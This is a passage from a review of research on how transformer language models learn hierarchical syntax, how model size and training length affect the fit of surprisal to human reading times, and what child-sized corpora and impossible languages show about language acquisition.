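Mueller and colleagues also fine-tuned four models that other groups had pretrained on large text corpora. T5, mT5 and BART chose the correct first word in 87% to 99% of the English questions, and mBART in 59%. The pretraining text probably did not contain examples that showed which rule was correct. In a sample of 118 million sentences from mT5's corpus, Mueller and colleagues found 13 matching pairs of statement and question with two auxiliaries, none of which distinguished between the two rules. They concluded that transformers acquire a hierarchical bias from pretraining rather than starting with one.

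### Training past the plateau

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) disputed the second half of that conclusion. They trained transformers from scratch for 300,000 steps regardless of the validation score, with ten random seeds for each of five depths. Mean accuracy on the generalization set reached about 80% on datasets where earlier work had reported less than 20%, and several seeds came close to 100%. They called this delayed change "structural grokking", after the earlier finding, known as "grokking", that small networks can begin to generalize long after fitting their training data.

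In-domain validation accuracy cannot show when a network switches from the linear rule to the hierarchical one. The validation examples are new sentences of the same kinds as the training examples, so both rules get all of them right and accuracy stays at 100% throughout the switch. Early stopping normally guards against overfitting, but here it ends training when accuracy plateaus, possibly before the switch. Stopping on the generalization score instead would select the model using the same test that evaluates it, so the fair option is a long training run of fixed length.

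Murty and colleagues measured how much accuracy they would have lost by stopping early. With the best depth for each task, average accuracy on questions rose from just under 40% at the point where early stopping based on validation would have ended training to just under 90% at the end of the run. On the tense task, it rose from just under 50% to just under 80%.

Stopping training early therefore explains about 50 points on the question task. But even at the early stopping point, these models scored far above the 7% that Mueller and colleagues had found, so something else also differed, possibly depth. Murty and colleagues tried 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers and counted the seeds that passed 80% at some point in training. Most seeds did so at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep models rarely or never did. The earlier transformers had one to three layers, apart from some with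 twelve. Mueller and colleagues had also tried two layers, but chose one layer because it did better on in-domain data. Like the stopping criterion, in-domain performance doesn't show which of the two rules a model has learned.

Early stopping does not explain why the twelve-layer models failed. To test whether size alone could account for the success of the pretrained models, Mueller and colleagues replaced the weights of T5 and the others with random ones and trained them on the task for up to 500 epochs. Even at their best point in training, these models chose the right first word in only 40% to 50% of English questions. Murty and colleagues consider twelve layers too deep, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that the models had too many parameters for so little data.

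### The training objective

The earlier models also had a different training objective. Murty and colleagues used ordinary left-to-right language models, which learn to predict the statement and the question as one text. A sequence-to-sequence model learns to predict only the question. In the example with the waiting dogs, the statement, a marker that asks for a question, and the question total 21 tokens, including punctuation. The language model's loss covers all 21, while the sequence-to-sequence loss covers only the question's ten.

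Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five training objectives on five grammatical tasks in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, leaving out a few combinations that made no sense. They trained each model with five seeds, and every model on the question task ran for 300,000 steps, or 24 epochs. Nearly all the models reached about 100% accuracy on in-domain tests, but only language modelling gave high generalization accuracy on every task, averaging about 75% on English questions.

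The sequence-to-sequence models failed on questions despite the long training. Ahuja and colleagues varied their depth from 2 to 16 layers, their width from 64 to 1,024 and their number of attention heads, one at a time, and no setting matched the language model's score. These results are good evidence that longer training would not have made the models of 2021 and 2022 succeed, although Ahuja and colleagues did not test models with one or three layers in this search. A two-layer recurrent network likewise generalized hierarchically as a language model but not as a sequence-to-sequence model.

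Switching to sequence-to-sequence training changes the loss, but it also adds a separate encoder and raises the number of parameters from 18 to 25 million. Ahuja and colleagues' prefix language model allows a cleaner comparison. One version uses the same network as the language model and also reads left to right, differing only in that its loss leaves out the statement. At its best depth, twelve layers, it averaged 60% on English questions, compared with 76% for the language model. Three of its five seeds were perfect. Because seeds tend to succeed or fail completely, a single seed could change the average by more than this gap. On German questions and on passives, some versions did as well as the language model. Learning to predict the statement may therefore help, but it is not always necessary.

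Ahuja and colleagues explain the advantage of language modelling by simplicity. The linear rule is simpler if the only job is to choose an auxiliary, but a model of the whole text also has to capture how its other words depend on one another, and a hierarchical grammar may do all of this more compactly. They tested the idea on a small agreement task by scoring each candidate grammar G on the data D:

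P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G),

where the first factor measures fit and the second is larger for simpler grammars. Transformers generalized hierarchically where a hierarchical grammar scored higher. In a case where a linear grammar scored higher, they did not. This is a correlation over a few datasets, and it does not show that the networks carry out any such weighing.

In pruning experiments, Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of the attention heads in a trained language model, without changing any weights, to look for a part of the network that followed one rule. From about 9,000 steps, they could find a part that followed the hierarchical rule perfectly, while the whole network still scored only 5%. A part that followed the linear rule was present from about 6,000 steps to the end of training. The same search found no such part in randomly initialized networks. A model stopped at the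 plateau may therefore already contain the hierarchical rule without using it.

### The training sentences

All of these models were trained on statements to copy as well as on questions. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) changed the statements and kept the questions the same. They trained six-layer language models for 300,000 steps, with 50 seeds for each dataset.

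None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when there were no copying examples, or when the copied statements had relative clauses only at the end, as in the sentence about the dogs. Most seeds followed the rule when every copied statement had its relative clause on the subject (centre embedding). Every model scored 100% on in-domain questions in all three conditions.

This is probably because centre embedding separates a subject from its verb. To predict "does" rather than "do" in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", a model has to connect the verb to "walrus" across a clause of variable length. A tree captures that connection much better than short-range word patterns do.

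Qin and colleagues next mixed the two kinds of copied statements and measured how much each model's generalization accuracy changed between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0%, but mixed data produced more runs that kept swinging between the rules. For those runs, even the score at 300,000 steps depends on where in the swing training stops. This instability also matters for the depth results of Murty and colleagues, since a run that passed 80% once and fell back would count as a success.

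The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 and varied how many syntax trees they were built from. With fewer than five trees, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. Between 5 and 20 trees, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

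Qin and colleagues conclude that structural grokking comes from competition between the two kinds of training sentence. Without that competition, a model learns one rule or the other straight away. Early stopping would then distort results most on mixed corpora like the original set.

### Which explanations are compatible

The explanations from data and from the objective fit together well. A language model can learn about structure from centre-embedded statements because it has to predict their verbs, whereas a sequence-to-sequence model receives the whole statement as input and can copy it word by word. This difference would explain why the original data were enough for language models but not for the others. However, neither study varied the objective and the copied sentences together, and the partial success of prefix language models suggests that the difference is not the full explanation.

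Early stopping is compatible with both explanations for language models, which often learn the hierarchical rule late. But it conflicts with the training objective as an explanation for the earlier failures. Murty and colleagues attributed those failures to early stopping and unsuitable depth, but when Ahuja and colleagues trained sequence-to-sequence models for a long time, the models failed at every depth tested. Mueller and colleagues' narrower claim that pretraining gives sequence-to-sequence models a hierarchical bias they otherwise lack has held up, but their broader suggestion that hierarchical generalization requires far more language than a child hears has not held up, because small language models can generalize hierarchically from 100,000 artificial examples.

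### Replications from 2025

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, doubled the training to 600,000 steps and used 80 seeds per setting. When 10% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, average accuracy jumped from near 0 to about 80%, but some seeds were at 0% and most of the rest were between 80% and 100%. Some seeds still followed the linear rule even when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. Longer training therefore does not bring every run to the hierarchical rule. These results seem to conflict with the reliable success that Qin and colleagues reported for varied, centre-embedded data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their own data may not have been varied enough.

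Depth mattered again. When 90% of statements were centre-embedded, three-layer models' scores clustered around 70% and few reached 100%, whereas most six-layer models reached 100% and some fell to 0%. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found the same division into linear and hierarchical groups among 79 language models with perfect in-domain accuracy on questions. On a separate task, judging whether brackets are properly nested, its one-layer models never learned the hierarchical rule, and two-layer models learned it more often than three-layer ones.

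First-word accuracy may make all these results look better than they are. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained five-layer language models to convergence and measured the probability they gave to complete answers. On English questions, an ordinary transformer favoured the correct first word but gave the complete question formed by the linear rule a higher probability than the correct one. A version with a built-in stack, a memory suited to nested clauses, gave the correct complete question an average probability of 32%. These models had only about 200,000 parameters, roughly a ninetieth as many as Ahuja and colleagues' models, so larger models trained for longer may do better on complete questions.

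## Model size, training tokens and the prediction of human reading times

Longer training often helped in the grammar experiments. But training past a certain point usually makes a model worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, even though it keeps getting better at predicting text. Researchers first attributed this to model size. Experiments on a suite of models trained on identical text then showed that size mattered only after long training.

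### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context. It is the loss on a single word, here in bits:

S(wₜ) = −log₂ P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A word's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, words with higher surprisal take more effort to process, so surprisal should predict reading times.

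To test a language model's surprisal, researchers record how long people spend on each word of a text and fit two regressions to the times. The baseline regression uses simple properties, such as the word's length and its position in the sentence. The second regression adds surprisal. The score is the gain in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a regression gives to the recorded times:

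ΔLL = LL(baseline + surprisal) − LL(baseline).

In an ordinary linear regression on n reading times, the gain equals n/2 times the logarithm of the ratio of the two mean squared errors. With 100,000 reading times, lowering the squared error by 0.1% gives a gain of about 50. Gains grow with the number of observations, so they are comparable only within one dataset.

### Larger models, poorer predictions

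Several earlier groups had found that models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better. Many of their models were small ones that they had trained themselves. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found the opposite in 17 released models from three families: GPT-2 (124 million to 1.6 billion parameters), GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion) and OPT (125 million to 66 billion). The reading times came from Natural Stories, in which 181 people read ten stories by pressing a button to reveal each word, and Dundee, in which an eye tracker followed ten people as they read newspaper editorials. On both datasets, surprisal from the smallest model in each family improved predictions of reading times the most, and the improvement shrank steadily as model size increased.

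The models in a family share their training data, so comparing them is a reasonable test of size, but only at that family's amount of training. The training sets held about 15 billion tokens for GPT-2, 247 billion for GPT-Neo and 180 billion for OPT. OPT models generally predicted reading times better than GPT-2 models of the same size, so size can't explain that difference. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the results either, because GPT-Neo had the largest training set and did no better than OPT. The families also differ in which texts they trained on. Oh and Schuler suggested that, beyond a certain level, the amount of data might matter less than the number of parameters. But all 17 models had finished training on billions of tokens, so the comparison could not show whether size has the same effect earlier in training.

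### Eight models trained on the same text

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia suite in 2023 so that others could study how models change during training. The eight models in this comparison have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All of them trained on the same batches in the same order, with 2,097,152 tokens per step for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI also published checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can isolate the effect of size by comparing models at the same checkpoint, or the effect of training length by comparing checkpoints of one model.

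Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, compared models of different sizes at different points in training. Most of the models fit reading times best after 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, when size had no clear effect. After 300 billion tokens, the smaller the model, the better it fit. The effect of size therefore depends on the length of training, and the 2022 finding that larger models fit worse applies to models at the end of long training. Oh and Schuler now attributed the poor fit of large models mainly to the amount of training data.

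Oh and Schuler also trained eight models, with 6 to 70 million parameters, on the first 10,000 of Pythia's batches (21 billion tokens). At the end of training, a model with about 20 million parameters fit reading times best. Larger models did worse, as in 2022, and so did smaller ones, as in the earlier studies that had favoured better language models. Both results can therefore hold, over different ranges of model size. The fit of some of the smaller models peaked later, at around 2,000 steps, and then levelled off instead of declining. Oh and Schuler think these models are too small to learn the overly accurate predictions that hurt the fit.

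### Rare words

In a 2022 study, names were among the words whose reading times larger models most underestimated. Suppose a small model gives "Presley" a probability of 1/16 after "Elvis", and a larger one gives it 1/2. The word's surprisal falls from 4 bits to 1, so the regression predicts a shorter reading time, but people don't read names that quickly.

In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) traced this to word frequency. They divided the words of four reading datasets into fifths by frequency, and the disadvantage of larger models was greatest for the rarest fifth. In the Pythia checkpoints, surprisal hardly depended on size up to step 1,000. From step 2,000, larger models gave rare words lower surprisal than smaller ones did, and the errors in predicting reading times for those words grew. This accounts for both the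 peak and the late effect of size.

Another possible explanation was that the models had memorised the test texts, many of which are available online. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, tested this by training models of 28, 70 and 162 million parameters on 20.9 billion tokens that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any test passage. The larger models still fit reading times worse on all five datasets. When Oh and colleagues trained the models further on the test passages, the larger models' disadvantage grew. The effect therefore occurs without memorisation, though memorisation can exaggerate it.

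### Where the peak falls

The location of the peak, at 2 billion tokens, is less certain than the rise and fall around it. The Pythia checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 1.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. The regressions also left out word frequency, and Oh and Schuler acknowledge that including it could move the peak. Every model used the same batch size, so 2 billion tokens always meant 1,000 updates, and the peak could depend on the number of updates rather than the number of tokens. In the models that Oh and Schuler trained with Pythia's settings, the learning rate was still rising at that point because the warm-up lasted 1,430 steps.

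Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch with several batch sizes, and the peak in how well they predicted human reading times moved. On three of four datasets, the peak came around when specialised attention heads formed. Heads are the parallel units of attention. Some learn to copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and others learn to link grammatically related words. In a two-layer model with batches of four sequences, these heads formed by about 64 million tokens and roughly 16,000 updates, compared with 2 billion tokens and 1,000 updates in Pythia, so they do not form at a fixed number of either.

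It is less clear whether the heads cause the decline. Switching them off one at a time did not reliably improve the fit. Most models trained with a penalty on grammatical attention ended up with a better fit than an ordinary model, though for many of them the fit still declined. A penalty on copying gave mixed results.

The reading material also matters. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Pythia-style models on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on three eye-tracking datasets. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood for the total time spent on each word, averaged over later training checkpoints.

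| Reading material | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model predicts reading times best on the novel and by far the worst on the encyclopedia-style passages. Differences in training can't explain this, because the same five models produced all three rows. The amount of training that gives the best fit also varies with the text and the reading measure. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model on the news reports, the fit to total reading time was best after 2.5 billion tokens, but the fit to the first fixation on each word was best after 170 million. On the novel, no measure peaked before 13 billion.

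Genre probably doesn't explain the difference, because the novel is a translation of Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, and Oh and colleagues found that larger models do worse on the English original. The two datasets also differ in language and readers, and either could be responsible. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) reports an exception in English, where the medium version of GPT-2 consistently beat the small one on OneStop, a large eye-tracking dataset from 2025. Larger models therefore often do worse after long training, but not always.

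### Short-range statistics

An n-gram model predicts a word from only the n − 1 words before it, so a bigram model uses one previous word and a trigram model uses two. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect such short-range word statistics. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain has to start planning the next eye movement before that time is up. This probably leaves too little time to work out how the word fits all of the preceding text.

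Michaelov and Levy measured how closely each checkpoint's surprisal resembled bigram surprisal and how closely it tracked reading times. Across three model families, two English datasets and several measures of reading time, these two quantities correlated at 0.88 to 0.99. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise and then fall during training will correlate. In the Chinese results, n-gram resemblance and fit to reading times did not fall in proportion. Between its peak and the end of training, the largest model's resemblance to trigram surprisal fell by the same amount on the novel and the news reports, but its fit to total reading time fell by 3% on the novel and 24% on the news reports. Zhu and colleagues caution that their n-gram model, trained on Wikipedia, may suit the novel poorly.

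*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) disputes the claim that large models are poor models of human reading. Earlier studies took surprisal from a model's last layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues converted the internal states of earlier layers directly into word probabilities. When they used each model's best layer, larger models generally did as well as smaller ones or better, but larger models still did worse on one dataset, in which people chose between two possible next words.

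*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that this analysis picks the best layer for each dataset and measures its fit on the same data, which favours large models because they have more layers to pick from. But layer selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in many of the billion-parameter models around 80% of layers beat the best last-layer score in the model's family. Early layers also resemble a bigram model more than late ones do, which fits Michaelov and Levy's proposal.

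### Learning phases across different setups

The timing of the peak and the effect of size both depend on the setup, but the general course of learning seems to depend on it much less. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. These include Pythia models trained on the Pile, with extra random seeds from the PolyPythias project, and reproductions of GPT-2 trained on OpenWebText.

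Michaelov and colleagues tested how well three simple quantities predicted the probability that each checkpoint gave to words in ordinary sentences: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. All the models went through three phases. At first, their predictions increasingly followed word frequency. Then they followed frequency less and 5-gram probability more, and finally both influences levelled off. When frequency's influence peaked, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. The predictions of larger models later diverged further from word frequency, which is consistent with their low surprisal for rare words.

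Confounds are a smaller problem when models behave alike, since the effects of the confounds would have to cancel out each time. The agreement between Pythia and GPT-2 is good evidence that the phases don't depend on one corpus, tokenizer or batch size. But both are transformers, so their agreement can't show whether other architectures go through the same phases.

Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 matched models: six seeds each of a Pythia transformer, Mamba (a state-space model, which carries a compressed state from token to token) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). All had 130 to 169 million parameters and used the same tokenizer. For each seed, the three architectures processed the same OpenWebText sequences at the same steps, so differences in data or batch size could not create or hide a difference between architectures. From step 80 (about 42 million tokens) onward, the correlation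 between the word probabilities of any two models was at least 0.93, even across architectures.

The matched models trained for only 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Pythia's fit to reading times peaks at roughly that point, so this comparison doesn't show whether the three architectures would remain as similar when the fit later declines.

All the models went through the phases in the same order, but at different points in training. Models trained on OpenWebText generally reached them in fewer steps than Pythia did, even though each of their steps covered only a quarter as many tokens. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, while the larger GPT-2 model entered them later than the smaller one.

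## Child-directed speech and impossible languages: claims about language acquisition

By the age of six, an English-speaking child has heard at most about 50 million words and has nearly adult grammar. RoBERTa's corpus held 30 billion words, at least 600 times as many. A model trained on that much text can show that grammar is in principle learnable from text, but not that a child could learn it from what children hear. Chomsky's argument for innate constraints rests on how little evidence children get, so linguists who want to test it train models on child-sized corpora. The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest since 2023, invites groups to train the best model they can on 10 million or 100 million words.

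Later studies have disputed two claims from this research. One is that speech addressed to children is unusually good training text. The other is that language models learn real languages more easily than languages no human could learn.

### Scoring grammar with minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "where does the bird go?" and "where does the birds go?". A left-to-right model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total log-probability. The score is the share of pairs passed, so guessing gives 50%. The test needs no fine-tuning, which removes one source of differences between studies.

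The standard English test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and covers 12 areas of grammar. Many of its words rarely or never occur in speech to children. Zorro, a similar test with 23 sets of 2,000 pairs, uses simpler words that are about equally common in the children's and adults' texts it was built to compare.

Masked models give no such total directly, so researchers have to approximate it. One method hides each token of a sentence x in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens:

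Σₜ log p(xₜ | x with xₜ hidden).

A method that needs less compute gives the model the whole sentence once, with no tokens masked, and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. The choice between the two methods greatly affected the results.

### BabyBERTa

Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021), in *BabyBERTa*, trained a small version of RoBERTa on about 5 million words of American English speech to children aged one to six, taken from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. The model scored 80.5% on Zorro, a test that Huebner and colleagues designed for this study, and the base version of RoBERTa scored 81.0%.

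| | RoBERTa-base | BabyBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 30 billion words, mostly from the web | 5 million words of speech to children |
| Passes over the corpus | More than 40 | Up to 10 |
| Parameters | 125 million | 8 million |
| Vocabulary | 50,265 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Batch | About 8,000 long sequences | 16 single sentences |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| Prediction targets left visible | 10% | None |

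The corpora differ in size by a factor of 6,000. Counting repeats, RoBERTa processed at least 24,000 times as many words.

The change in the last row of the table had the largest effect. When Huebner and colleagues dropped BERT's practice of leaving some target tokens visible, the Zorro score rose from 56.4% to 80.5%. But they had scored the models on sentences with no tokens hidden. A model trained with visible targets learns that a visible token is often the correct prediction, so it gives a high probability to any visible token, grammatical or not. When they scored the models again with each token hidden in turn, most of the differences changed.

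| Model and corpus | Nothing hidden | Each token hidden in turn |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa, 5 million words of speech to children | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| The same, with some targets left visible | 60.5 | 77.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, the same 5 million words | 59.9 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, 10 million words of Wikipedia and books | 64.4 | 78.1 |
| RoBERTa-base, 30 billion words | 82.5 | 90.2 |

(BabyBERTa's 77.9 is an average over ten runs, while the 80.5 comes from the best of three.)

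When the tokens are hidden, the near-tie between BabyBERTa and RoBERTa becomes a 12-point gap, while leaving targets visible barely lowers BabyBERTa's score. The rest of BabyBERTa's configuration does help. With a smaller network, a smaller vocabulary and single-sentence inputs, it scores 5 points above RoBERTa-base trained on the same corpus of child-directed speech. But RoBERTa-base matches BabyBERTa's score when trained on 10 million words of ordinary written text. On BLiMP, BabyBERTa scored 61.6% and the full RoBERTa 85.4%, though BLiMP's vocabulary puts BabyBERTa at a disadvantage.

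Huebner and colleagues published all these figures and warned that a scoring method can favour one model over another. They preferred the method that leaves the sentence intact because people also judge sentences whole. That is a fair reason to want models that do well under this method, but it doesn't make the method fair for comparing what two differently trained models know. On a later revision of Zorro, described on the page for Hugging Face's *BabyBERTa 2*, the best BabyBERTa scored 80.3% and RoBERTa-base scored 82.6%.

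The comparison with RoBERTa can't show whether speech to children is better training text, because the models differ in many other ways. To test this, Huebner and colleagues trained BabyBERTa on three corpora for 260,000 steps each. It averaged 77.2% on Zorro with speech to children, 73.0% with Wikipedia, and 79.0% with news articles, most of them rewritten for schoolchildren. Each training example was one sentence, and Wikipedia's sentences are almost four times as long as those in the child corpus, so the Wikipedia model did worse than the child-speech model despite processing much more text. It was weakest on questions, which make up 42% of the sentences in the child corpus and under 1% of those in Wikipedia. On BLiMP, the Wikipedia model did better than the child-speech model, scoring 64.6% compared with 61.6%.

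### Corpora of equal size

*Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024) compared five English corpora of about 29 million words each. GPT-2, a left-to-right model, scored 78.3% on Zorro after training on CHILDES, 78.2% after Wikipedia, 81.0% after film and television subtitles, and 82.9% after the mixed corpus of the BabyLM challenge. In this setup, training on speech to children gave no advantage over Wikipedia and worse results than training on more varied text.

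The results for RoBERTa are harder to interpret. It scored between 58% and 63% on four of the corpora and 78.5% on the fifth, a set of conversations that GPT-4 wrote for the study. The low scores probably reflect configuration, because Huebner and colleagues had found that RoBERTa-base does badly on so little text. Each GPT-4 conversation was also a separate training example, whereas the other corpora were cut into fixed-length chunks, so some of the 16-point lead may come from the formatting.

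Feng and colleagues also tested whether the order of the training text matters. Huebner and colleagues had found that training on speech to children before news articles gave 80.3%, against 74.3% for the reverse, and they suggested that simple speech prepares a model for harder text. But when Feng and colleagues sorted CHILDES by the age of the child, GPT-2 scored 75.6% with the youngest first, 77.6% with the oldest first and 76.9% in random order. These differences are about as large as the spread between seeds. Huebner and colleagues ordered two corpora, while Feng and colleagues ordered conversations within one, but the newer result does not support the idea that children hear language in a helpful sequence.

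Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, also varied the training objective and the language. They trained left-to-right and masked models, with 8 layers and 13 to 15 million parameters, on either CHILDES or an equally large sample of Wikipedia, using 4.3 million words of English, 2.3 million of French and 3.8 million of German. They tested the models on BLiMP, Zorro and CLAMS, which covers subject-verb agreement in several languages. The table gives percentages averaged over three seeds, with CHILDES first and Wikipedia second.

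| Test | Left-to-right model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 61 / 61 | 59 / 59 |
| Zorro | 76 / 69 | 66 / 67 |
| CLAMS, English | 60 / 71 | 57 / 63 |
| CLAMS, French | 64 / 80 | 59 / 69 |
| CLAMS, German | 69 / 81 | 70 / 75 |

Training on speech to children gives better results only for the left-to-right model on Zorro, and two of the 23 sets of pairs account for nearly three quarters of that lead. In one, the model has to prefer "can the husband change?" to "can the husband changes?". The CHILDES model gets 91% of these right and the Wikipedia model 31%. The other set contrasts "would William ever keep the movie?" with the same words in the order of a statement, and the scores are 65% and 8%. Without these two sets, the CHILDES model would average 76% and the Wikipedia model 74%. The Wikipedia model's training text contains almost no questions, so the model has had little chance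 to learn how they work. It does better than the CHILDES model on agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "the brother by the lion is red", scoring 83% against 55%.

Word frequency could have confounded the CLAMS results, because some of the test words are rare in one corpus. "Author" occurs 673 times in the Wikipedia sample but only twice in CHILDES. Padovani and colleagues therefore built new agreement tests from common and rare words that occur in both corpora. They made one set using CHILDES frequencies and another using Wikipedia frequencies, and scored only the verb. The Wikipedia models still did better on both sets in all three languages. On the English set based on CHILDES frequencies, they scored 72% and the CHILDES models 63%. Padovani and colleagues suggest that repetition in CHILDES is part of the reason. In its English text, the number of different three-word sequences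 is only 28% of the total, compared with 68% for Wikipedia, so a model can rely more on memorising.

Padovani and colleagues also rescored the released BabyBERTa models on Zorro, hiding tokens as they did for their own masked models. The original version scored 66% and the one with visible targets scored 68%, which confirms that visible targets do little harm under this kind of scoring. But both scores are about ten points below those Huebner and colleagues reported with hidden tokens, and neither group explains why.

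### The 2026 retrospective

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) compares the published scores from nine papers on learning grammar from small corpora, without training any new models. The nine include Padovani and colleagues' paper, reports and winning entries from the first three BabyLM challenges, and two studies of models trained on CHILDES. BabyBERTa is not included.

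The training setups vary widely. The corpora range from 1 million to 100 million words, and the models from about 15 to 125 million parameters. Every paper is about learning under childlike conditions, but the share of transcribed speech in the corpus ranges from none to all. The second BabyLM challenge let entrants use their own data, and the winner's corpus was only about 19% speech. Most models went through their corpus 3 to 10 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The BabyLM organisers set no limit on passes until the third challenge, which allowed ten. They argue that people can return to remembered language, but Bazin and colleagues object that this assumes a lot about memory without evidence.

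The table shows the models trained on 100 million words.

| Model | Objective | Transcribed speech | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | Masked | 0% | 80 |
| ELC-BERT | Masked | 56% | 85 |
| GPT-BERT | Masked and left-to-right | 19% | 86 |
| Simple Diffusion | Masked | 58% | 77 |
| GPT-2 | Left-to-right | 58% | 75 |

The finding that none of these models reaches the human score on BLiMP, which is close to 90% for individual adults, holds up well. The models do far worse on the constructions that linguists cite in arguments for innate grammar. On PoSH-Bench, a 2026 test of such constructions, GPT-2 scored 65% after training on 10 million words of mostly spoken text and 69% after 50 million. A transformer trained on CHILDES chose the hierarchical rule for forming questions only 26% of the time. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these experiments neither confirm nor refute Chomsky's argument,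 although some psycholinguists and philosophers have claimed that they refute it.

The evidence that most learning happens within the first 10 million words is also fairly good, because it includes a series of similar models. MiniBERTa scored 59% on BLiMP after training on 1 million words, 73% on 10 million and 80% on 100 million. The size of the later gain is less clear for the contest winners, because Bazin and colleagues give GPT-BERT's score at 10 million words as 81% in one place and 71% in another. Its gain from the larger corpus is therefore either 5 or 15 points.

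Their claim that masked models learn grammar better than left-to-right models is much weaker. It rests on a comparison between a plain GPT-2 baseline and contest entries that had been tuned to win. In the studies that trained both kinds of model on the same text, the left-to-right models matched or beat the masked ones. Padovani and colleagues found this on BLiMP and Zorro, and Feng and colleagues' GPT-2 beat RoBERTa by at least 17 points on four of five corpora and tied on the fifth. Masked models might still overtake left-to-right ones with longer training or better settings, as they did in the BERT comparisons.

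Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from speech to children, which agrees with the matched studies. They infer that language models and children learn in different ways, because a good model of a child should respond to more childlike input, but this goes further than the evidence. They list both of Padovani and colleagues' left-to-right models at 61% on Zorro, but that is the BLiMP score, and the original paper reports 76% and 69% on Zorro. The corpus clearly does affect what these models learn. On PoSH-Bench, training on 10 million words of the speech-heavy corpus gave 65%, compared with 49% for Wikipedia, while in French, Wikipedia led by a similar margin on agreement. The effects depend on the construction and partly cancel when a benchmark averages over many constructions.

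### Languages that no human could learn

If language models learned any pattern equally well, their success with real languages would reveal little about human learning. Chomsky and two co-authors argued this in the *New York Times* in 2023, calling such models "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by rewriting the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus according to rules that no human language follows and training GPT-2 from scratch on each version, with five seeds. The examples below rewrite "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2's tokenizer splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf".

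| Language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One scrambled order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | A fixed scramble within each group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Partial reversal | Everything after a marker (R) runs backwards | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
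| Counting rule | The verb's ending (S) comes four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

The measure was perplexity on 10,000 held-out sentences, rewritten in the same way. For most of these languages, the comparison with English has a sound basis in information theory. If a rule f can be undone, the rewritten text is exactly as unpredictable as the original,

H(f(X)) = H(X),

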